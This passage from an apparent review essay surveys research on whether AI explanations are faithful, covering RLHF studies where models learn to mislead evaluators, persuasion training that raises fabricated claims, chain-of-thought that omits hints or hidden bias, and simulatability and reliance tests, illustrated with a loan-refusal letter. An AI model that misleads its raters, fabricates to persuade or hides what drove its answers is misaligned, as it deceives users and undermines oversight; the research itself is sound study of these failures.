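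Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that the language model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and made other changes, including using a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They agree that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how large the effect is in ordinary training.

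This is a strong objection to the findings on correctness, but it is less reassuring about faithfulness, because someone judging faithfulness normally lacks the relevant evidence, like the reward model that never saw the story. A loan officer can check C's missed payments in the file but can't check whether they influenced the model. Giving the officer more of the file would make the letter's facts more accurate without making the letter a more faithful account of the decision.

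#### Persuasion as the only goal

A model rewarded only for changing minds can learn to make things up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded two Qwen3 models only for how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs. With a stubborn receiver, the larger model's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Both models also made substantially more fabricated claims. After 100 training steps, the rate of using false information was 0.73 with a neutral receiver and nearly 1 with a stubborn one.

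Ordinary approval training is less extreme and doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 people read short texts on political questions. Training a model on persuasive arguments increased its texts' effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other, added only 0.03. The evidence that approval training increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is also limited. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes that evidence as mostly observational.

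#### Longer explanations

Length could win approval for an explanation without making it any better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers and asked how likely each was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

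In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who chose explanations by users' confidence would therefore choose longer ones, and users would be no better at spotting mistakes.

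### A test of selection and faithfulness

Wen's and Steyvers's experiments are about whether answers were correct, but a model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer or give a false account of how it reached a right one. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) measured how selection affects faithfulness. They gave a language model information it was told not to use, then checked whether it used the information and whether its explanation mentioned this.

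In one setting, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about a person with a stated job, such as a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers generated up to 16 responses to each sentence and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. To find out how much the job affected the choice, they replaced it with a neutral word such as "person".

When the model gave a single response, it chose the stereotypical pronoun 56.7% of the time, 7.6 points more than when the job was hidden. When the best of 16 responses was selected, the rate rose to 72.4% and the difference to 20.9 points. The share of explanations that mentioned using the stereotype rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Selection therefore favoured responses that relied on the stereotype, and most of their explanations didn't mention it.

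The results are less clear in the other setting, where the model solved algebra problems with a worked solution in view that it was told not to consult. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions of using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But the advantage from having the solution in view shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the extra accuracy probably came from picking better answers rather than from more copying. Ferreira and colleagues also count individual unfaithful explanations, which became more common in both settings as the number of candidates grew. This count may be inflated in the algebra setting, because it compares a selected answer to the version with the solution against a randomly drawn answer to the version without it.

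They also trained the model on the reward models' preferences. In the pronoun setting, 13.7% of explanations were unfaithful before training. After training, the rate was 20.8% with one reward model and 13.2% with the other, so whether training increases or reduces unfaithfulness can depend on the reward model.

In the algebra setting, the reward model gave higher scores to correct answers, but scored them lower if the explanation disclosed the use of the forbidden solution. Disclosure reveals that a rule was broken, so a judge who sees only the text has a reason to prefer explanations that omit it. The postcode letter has the same disadvantage. These experiments used small language models and automated judges, so they don't give a value of ρ for human ratings, but they show how it could become negative.

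To fix this, the researchers gave the reward model evidence about the computation. If hiding the forbidden information changed the model's answer, they added a sentence to the response to disclose that the model had used it, and the reward model scored the longer text. In the pronoun setting, this reduced unfaithful explanations after training with the same reward model from 20.8% to 10.7%. Versions of this remedy reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. The two-model argument predicts this improvement, since the reward model no longer had to rely on the explanation alone.

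Rating each step of the reasoning separately may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned to write steps that a reward model rates as sound but that have no bearing on the final answer.

### What language models leave out of their reasons

Researchers mostly use misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to measure how often a model's stated reasons omit what drove its answer. They count only the cases where the model follows the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights and six kinds of hint. These models acknowledged the hints 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often,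 at 35.5%.

Those rates are for the model's whole chain of thought, but users may read and rate only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by the hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
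|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the answers didn't mention the hint. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints most often in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5% of its cases here, the hint appeared in the reasoning and not in the answer. For Qwen3.5-27B, that figure was 19.6%.

Young suggests that training may have taught models to leave material that might look suspicious out of their answers but keep it in their reasoning, where it is useful. That would fit with selection by approval, but it is a hypothesis, because the study did not vary the training. Some omissions may also occur simply because answers are much shorter than the reasoning.

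The exact rates are uncertain too. Young's search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which could appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, and the search would miss paraphrases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three automatic ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. The overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between methods, and the rates for one kind of hint differed by as much as 43.4 points. The ranking of the models also depended on the method.

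In a newer study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested less artificial influences. They gave 15 models signs of what the user believed, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails or browsing history. They then counted how often an answer followed the user's preference without the reasoning recording a decision to tailor it. In all 15 models, this happened 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the signs came through the tool. Telling the models to name their sources narrowed the gap for seven of them, but for four of those seven, this was mainly because unrecorded tailoring to the user's message became more common.

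Hidden influences also affect decisions about people. In the hiring part of their study, Arcuschin and colleagues changed details such as a candidate's name or pronouns. In several models, this shifted interview offer rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points in favour of women and Black candidates, and the stated reasons usually didn't include gender or race. However, across the hiring, loan and admissions tasks, when a model showed no hidden bias on a listed factor, this was usually because it had openly included the factor in its reasons.

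Asking a model what influenced its answer may not help much. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning that reliably changed their answers. When asked afterwards, the models rarely acknowledged this influence, especially if the inserted text was extreme.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model received. In one of its examples, a model given a hint reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear. The hint may have worked by prompting this strained reading, which would then have been part of how the model reached its answer.

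The same could be true of the loan decisions that Claude Sonnet 4 justified by citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The ratio may have counted both times, with religion affecting how much weight it got. But a refused applicant who reads about the ratio will wrongly assume that another applicant with the same finances would also have been refused. Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader will conclude from the reasons given.

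### Deliberate concealment and honest tailoring

Someone who wants to hide how a model works can also use ratings as a guide. Lyu and colleagues cite research on predicting reoffending, college admissions and credit in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's use of race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanation of a bail model hid this kind of use from law students. User ratings are a poor defence, because an explanation that successfully misleads users will also seem acceptable to them.

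The bank could send C the same false letter without meaning to deceive anyone. If it picks whichever of ten drafts officers approve of most, a draft that is truthful about the postcode probably won't be chosen. Intent still matters for deciding who is to blame.

Explanations can still be adapted to their readers. Lyu and colleagues point out that a developer and an ordinary user may need entirely different forms of explanation. The bank could tell C about the postcode in one plain sentence, or add a map or instructions for an appeal. All of these versions could be true, and the bank could ask officers which is clearest.

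Steyvers and colleagues give an example of tailoring that makes an explanation more informative. They simulated matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that people would read "I am not sure" when the model assigned its answer a low probability. In the simulation, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

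Herman proposes that researchers first produce the most faithful explanation they can in a readable format, and check it with computed measures instead of user ratings. Only then would they adapt it to the reader, for instance by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10. They could then measure how much accuracy the simplification loses in describing the model, but only if they check faithfulness again after the cut.

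She also considers building the reader's expectations into the method itself. The method would then minimise its usual error plus a penalty,

C × Σ(uᵢ − eᵢ)²,

where uᵢ is what the user expects in case i, eᵢ is what the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. A larger C moves the explanation towards the user's beliefs, even if they are wrong. The advantage is that the concession is explicit and researchers can adjust it, but they would have to find out what each user believes, which Herman admits is expensive and never complete.

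A simpler approach is to test for faithfulness first and use ratings only to choose among the explanations that pass. Suppose ratings and faithfulness are unrelated and the bank has ten drafts. The best-rated draft has an expected rating 1.54 standard deviations above average, but only average expected faithfulness. If the bank first discards the five least faithful drafts, the expected rating of the best-rated remaining draft falls to 1.16 standard deviations above average, while its expected faithfulness rises to 0.74 above average. These figures assume a perfect measure of faithfulness, so the gain would be smaller with erasure tests or other imperfect measures.

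## Does testing whether people can predict the model do better?

A researcher could have loan officers predict what the bank's model will do with an application, instead of asking whether they understand the model. An officer who feels sure but is wrong will do badly on this test. The researcher scores predictions against the model's actual decisions, so an explanation letter that misrepresents the model can lower an officer's score even if it reads well. How well the test works depends on which applications it includes and whether the officer would have guessed right without the letter.

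### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, from 1 to 7. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation according to a later estimate. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts or film plots. Education doesn't remove the illusion. Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field.

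A fall in people's ratings of their own knowledge may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, rather than the discovery of a particular gap. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. A test score is therefore better evidence than a second rating.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who had read explanations of an AI system. Participants used a fictional lending platform where a model estimated each borrower's risk of default. They saw 16 loan requests at a time. The researchers used SHAP to shade each item on a request red if it raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load more requests or make up their own to see what the model predicted. They then wrote an account of how the model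 worked and answered eight questions about its predictions. They rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage.

| Average rating of own understanding | 107 crowd workers | 40 supervised participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not asked |
| After seeing explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an account of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
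| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The crowd workers got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would give 6/5 + 2/3, or about 1.87. The crowd workers did only a little better than that, even though a rating of 4 on this scale meant understanding the relative importance of the model's inputs. Their self-ratings didn't fall after they made the predictions, only after they saw their scores.

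A questionnaire given straight after the explanations would have recorded only the 4.75. But Chromik and colleagues didn't give anyone the prediction test before the explanations, so their results can't show whether the explanations helped people predict the model. People may have learned a little but overestimated how much.

### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Simulatability is how well a person, or a model standing in for one, can predict an AI system's outputs with the help of its explanations. Researchers test it in two main ways. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the system's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input.

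Some people would predict well with no explanation at all, so researchers need to compare accuracy with and without one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a compact notation for this. Let x be the original input, y the model's output for it, e the explanation and x′ the changed input. The predictor P makes two predictions:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′).

The researchers then run the model on x′ and mark both predictions. Over many cases,

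gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

Suppose the bank uses the postcode model, which refuses everyone from the south side. It has refused applicant C, who lives there, earns $29,000 and has missed three payments. Officers predict what the model would do with four altered versions of C's application. Some have read the truthful letter, which cites C's postcode, and others have read the false one, which cites low income and missed payments.

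| Change to C's application | Model's decision | Prediction after postcode letter | Prediction after income letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $75,000, no missed payments | refuse | refuse | approve |
| North-side address | approve | approve | refuse |
| Income of $60,000 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Four missed payments | refuse | refuse | refuse |

If an officer without a letter gets two of the four right, the postcode letter raises accuracy by 50 percentage points and the income letter lowers it by 25. People might well still rate the income letter higher.

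In the fourth row, both letters lead to the same prediction, so a test made up of such cases would show no difference between them.

### Early results with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed both kinds of simulation in 2017. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes its tests as the first to isolate the effect of explanations. In these tests, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two kinds of model. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earned over $50,000.

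In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new ones. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for altered inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right half the time. A student who always gave the correct answer would therefore score only 50%.

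Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods. LIME gives weights to the most influential inputs, and Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. The decision boundary method shows small edits that would flip the output, and the prototype method shows a similar known case. The composite method combines the other four. The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did".

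| Method | Rating, reviews | Gain in points, reviews | Rating, census | Gain in points, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the census data was statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test, the prototype method also had a significant gain, of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The estimates are also imprecise, typically by about 10 points either way.

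This study is well known for finding that ratings didn't predict whether explanations helped, though Hase and Bansal say they haven't shown there is no relationship. On the film reviews, when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4, the student's chance of predicting correctly differed by somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the census data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. At the upper end of these ranges, predictions would be about 15 points more accurate with an explanation rated 6 than with one rated 3, which would make ratings quite useful. Across the five methods in the table, average ratings and gains correlate at about 0.5 on both datasets, but five methods are far too few to draw a conclusion from. The study gives no good reason to rely on ratings, but it is only weak evidence that they are worthless.

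In one of its examples, an explanation was accurate but didn't help. The model judged a review that began "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" led to positive predictions. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". The rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so students couldn't use it to predict how the model would judge the altered version. Only seven of 13 responses to this item were correct after students had seen explanations.

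#### More confidence than accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with a language model's written explanations. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When people also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

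Explanations helped people predict the model when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, people relied on a persuasive detail and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

A researcher who only asked these people how well they could predict GPT-4 would have concluded that the explanations worked very well. But Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest and uneven.

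### Language models that explain themselves

Testing people is slow and expensive, so recent studies mostly use language models as the predictors. The largest, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models' explanations of their own answers. The models answered yes-or-no questions built from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For example, a model read a short description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer.

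For each patient, the researchers searched the dataset for another who differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain, and used that patient as the altered case. This avoids the medically impossible patients that random edits can produce. Moral dilemmas have no fixed list of features, so the researchers paired those differently. The pairs totaled 7,000, and five language models predicted the answers with and without the explanations. Four of the five were also among the 18 models that explained their answers.

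A gain of 10 points is more impressive when accuracy starts at 80% than at 50%, because there is less room to improve. The study therefore divides the gain by the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

This is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed. A value of 1 means every prediction became correct, and a negative value means the explanations added errors. In the bank example, the postcode letter scores 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the income letter scores −0.25/0.5 = −0.5.

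| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had statistically significant positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. More reasoning before answering made little difference. The explanations that models write for users helped the predictors more than the raw chain of thought, which was more than five times as long.

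Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be fully predicted. The researchers estimated that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would have given a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

#### When explanations made predictions worse

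The averages include some large failures. On the moral dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another, Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30.4%, meaning that predictors made about 30% more errors with its explanations than without them. Over all seven datasets, the same model's explanations reduced errors by about a third. The other Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models also had significantly negative results on the dilemmas.

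In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

The study calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. About 6% to 9% of explanations by the larger models met this definition, and up to 15% for the smallest. The label is a little too strong, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

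In the income task, changes to a person's education or occupation made such failures more likely, but changes to race or sex didn't, which is mildly reassuring about hidden discrimination. However, a factor that changes only a few decisions, like religion in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, would barely affect an average over thousands of pairs.

A later study found much less benefit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations didn't improve predictions. Explanations from versions with further training helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's answer, and these were often wrong. The study suggests that the two results may differ because the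 tasks differed. If so, the positive result may hold mainly for questions like those in the seven datasets, where a short list of features describes each case.

### Models that behave as people expect

Predicting a model is easy if it does what the reader would have done. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. For instance, people are more likely to reject a valid argument if it concludes that no birds can fly. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that a similar bias affects simulation tests. People predict the answer they believe is right, so they score well if the model is usually right.

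To test this, they used two models that answered questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. One was fairly accurate. They had trained the other to find the question's last word in the passage and give its first appearance as the answer. Crowd workers tried to predict each model's answer, with either no explanation or ten words highlighted by one of two methods. They saw the model's real answer after each attempt.

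| Share of the model's answers predicted | Accurate model | Model with the silly rule |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without explanations, people expected the model with the silly rule to give the true answer on 48% of the questions, three times as often as they predicted the answer it actually gave. They didn't work out the rule even after seeing its results on at least 15 questions. The highlights helped a great deal, but Integrated Gradients worked better for the accurate model and plain gradients for the one with the silly rule, so a researcher who tested only one model would have recommended the less helpful method for the other.

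The bank's record model is like the accurate model here. Officers already expect low income and missed payments to count against an applicant, so they'd predict the model's decisions fairly well without a letter, and a good letter would add little. The postcode model is a better test of an explanation because officers would guess wrong without one.

#### Explanations that contain the answer

In forward simulation, the explanation may state the output, a problem called leakage. A letter that begins "We refused your application because" lets any reader predict a refusal, whatever reasons follow. LIME's explanations include the model's predicted probability, which has the same effect. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had people predict the same cases that the explanations described.

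Hase and Bansal avoided leakage in their forward test by explaining some cases and testing students on others. González and colleagues object that people can't learn a model from so few examples, and will fall back on their beliefs. Some of Hase and Bansal's students did find it hard to remember what they had learned. González and colleagues instead showed highlights, limited to ten words, on the test questions. But ten words can easily include the model's answer, especially as the methods scored words by their influence on where the answer started and ended. With Integrated Gradients, people took half as long to predict the silly model's answers as they did without highlights, but they may have just picked the highlighted phrase rather than understood the rule.

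Counterfactual simulation is less open to leakage, because an explanation of why the model refused C doesn't include what the model would do if C moved to the north side.

### Can language models stand in for people?

A language model can make thousands of predictions in an afternoon, but its results may not apply to people. Hong and Roth also gave their test to language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for a weaker model, about 15 for a stronger one, and two for people. The rules may explain some of this difference, because the language models could apparently decline to guess and the people couldn't. On the questions that people answered, the language model matched their yes-or-no predictions about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

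The gain in accuracy from explanations also depends on how strong the predictor is. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 or 12 points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5. The gain therefore partly measures what the predictor didn't already know. Normalising the gain doesn't remove this effect completely, so researchers can't compare gains between studies that used different predictors.

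#### Predictors that ignore the explanations

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models may hardly use the explanations at all. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on new texts. One classifier, for example, guesses a person's profession from a short biography. Before predicting, the models saw a description of the task and, in most versions, examples of the classifier's decisions with explanations.

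The classifier was wrong about half of the new texts, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% with only the task description and the names of the possible answers. Even if they matched every correct output, they must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They seem to have done the task themselves and found the same texts confusing.

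Adding explanations changed these scores only slightly. In one comparison, one method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on the relevant professions. Telling the predictors to imitate the classifier generally made them less accurate. Explanations helped most on the difficult task of telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors couldn't rely on knowing the answer.

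One remedy is to hide the names of the answers, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". A predictor can no longer solve the task directly and has to learn what Class_0 means from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then help simply by revealing the hidden name. They added a baseline that explained each prediction only by naming the predicted class. For Class_0, the explanation was the concept "surgeon", which doesn't explain how the classifier recognises surgeons. This baseline beat every real explanation method because it revealed what the hidden labels stood for. Banning the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym would reveal the same thing.

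Poché and colleagues recommend that any test with hidden labels include this baseline, several predictors, and tasks that the predictors can't already do. Their four predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models may make more use of explanations. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't show even the small gains.

These findings don't overturn the positive result for language models' self-explanations, because a predictor that ignored the explanations would have shown no gain. But some of the gain may have little to do with the model's reasons. Without explanations, the five predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. The researchers regard this as a real correction, but any text that argued firmly for the original answer might make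 a predictor less inclined to expect a change. A placebic explanation would be a good way to check.

This matters more if developers train models to score well on these tests. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt telling a model that a simulator will use the model's reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question. If the simulator responds to something other than the reasons, the model could learn to supply that instead, much as training on approval can reward explanations for sounding right.

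### What a gain shows about faithfulness

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. This is reasonable for most explanations, but there are exceptions, such as a copy of the model's weights. The paper gives another, from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which a model correctly explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the same model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader also needs the weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

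The reverse inference, from better predictions to a faithful explanation, is less safe. Suppose the bank uses the postcode model and officers predict its decisions on 100 real applications. Most low earners with missed payments live on the south side, so officers who believe the income letter get 90 right, compared with 70 for officers with no letter. The false letter has a normalised gain of 20/30, or 67%, nearly twice the highest figure for any of the 18 language models. A disadvantage of drawing test cases from real data is that they keep these correlations between postcode, income and missed payments. To show that the letter is false, the test needs enough cases like applicant E, who has a good record but lives on the south side.

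*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* checks this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The second model had no information about how the first had reached its answer, so it could only offer reasons that seemed to fit.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
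| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and these differences were statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. It probably is, but explanations from another model, which was only guessing at the reasons, produced about 90% of the gain. Those guesses may often have been true, since models with similar training may weigh the same symptoms in similar ways. Even so, most of the gain can't count as evidence that a model reports its own reasoning. The small difference between the models' own explanations and the guesses is better evidence.

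A prediction test also can't distinguish between two models that give the same output for every input but compute it differently. A good average score is weak evidence about any particular letter to an applicant, as Gemma 3 12B's results on the moral dilemmas show. Success at prediction doesn't guarantee better decisions either, because Buçinca and colleagues found that results on prediction tasks didn't forecast how people performed on real tasks.

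A failed prediction is stronger evidence than a successful one, and an auditor can look for failures without recruiting a hundred officers. Readers contribute by interpreting the letter. Erasure tests are hard to apply to prose, but a reader can infer from the income letter that C would get the loan with a higher income and a clean record, and the auditor can then test this on the model.

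## Does measuring when people rely on the AI do better?

Loan officers normally have to decide whether to lend, not predict what the bank's model will do. The model helps them if they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. This is called appropriate reliance, and researchers can measure it from people's decisions if they know the right answers. For example, they could give officers 100 old applications from people who received loans, since the bank knows which of them repaid, and show the model's advice with an explanation. The officers don't have to rate their trust in the model, because their decisions show whether they followed its advice.

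### Deciding twice

In the usual design, a person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and explanation, and then decides again. The first decision shows what the person would have done without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used this design.

If the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the four in which the first decision and the advice agree. Someone who keeps an answer that the AI has confirmed may be relying on the AI or on their own judgement, and the data can't show which. From the other four outcomes they calculate two ratios:

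- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the advice was correct.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose an officer's first decision and the model's recommendation are both right for 30 of the 100 applications and both wrong for 10. In 40 cases only the model's is right, and in 20 only the officer's is. When a letter explains each recommendation, the officer switches to the model's correct answer in 30 of the 40 cases and keeps their own correct answer in 8 of the 20. A colleague who makes the same first decisions sees highlighted parts of the form instead of letters and is harder to persuade.

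| | Letters | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | 30/40 = 0.75 | 22/40 = 0.55 |
| Kept a correct answer (RSR) | 8/20 = 0.40 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Final accuracy | 68% | 68% |

The two kinds of explanation led to the same accuracy, but bad advice made the officer with letters give up 12 correct answers and the officer with highlights only four. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which would start to matter if the model got worse, or if wrongly approving a loan cost more than wrongly refusing one.

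Both officers also did slightly worse than the model alone, which was right 70% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for improving on the AI. If CA is the number of cases where only the AI began right and IA the number where only the person did, then people do better than the AI when

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA.

With letters, the officer corrects 8 of the model's mistakes but gets 10 applications wrong by ignoring good advice. With highlights, the figures are 16 and 18.

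Many researchers have counted how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and disagreeing with wrong advice. The officer with letters agreed with correct advice in 60 of 70 cases, but had already reached the right answer in 30 of them.

### Following more advice or judging it better

Neither ratio means much alone, because an officer who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR of 1 but an RAIR of 0. An officer who switches at random in 30% of disagreements has an RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. The two ratios add up to 1 for anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, so only a higher sum is evidence of judgement. The sum is 1.15 for the officer with letters and 1.35 for the officer with highlights.

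This check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. One group also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier, highlighted by LIME. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
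| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

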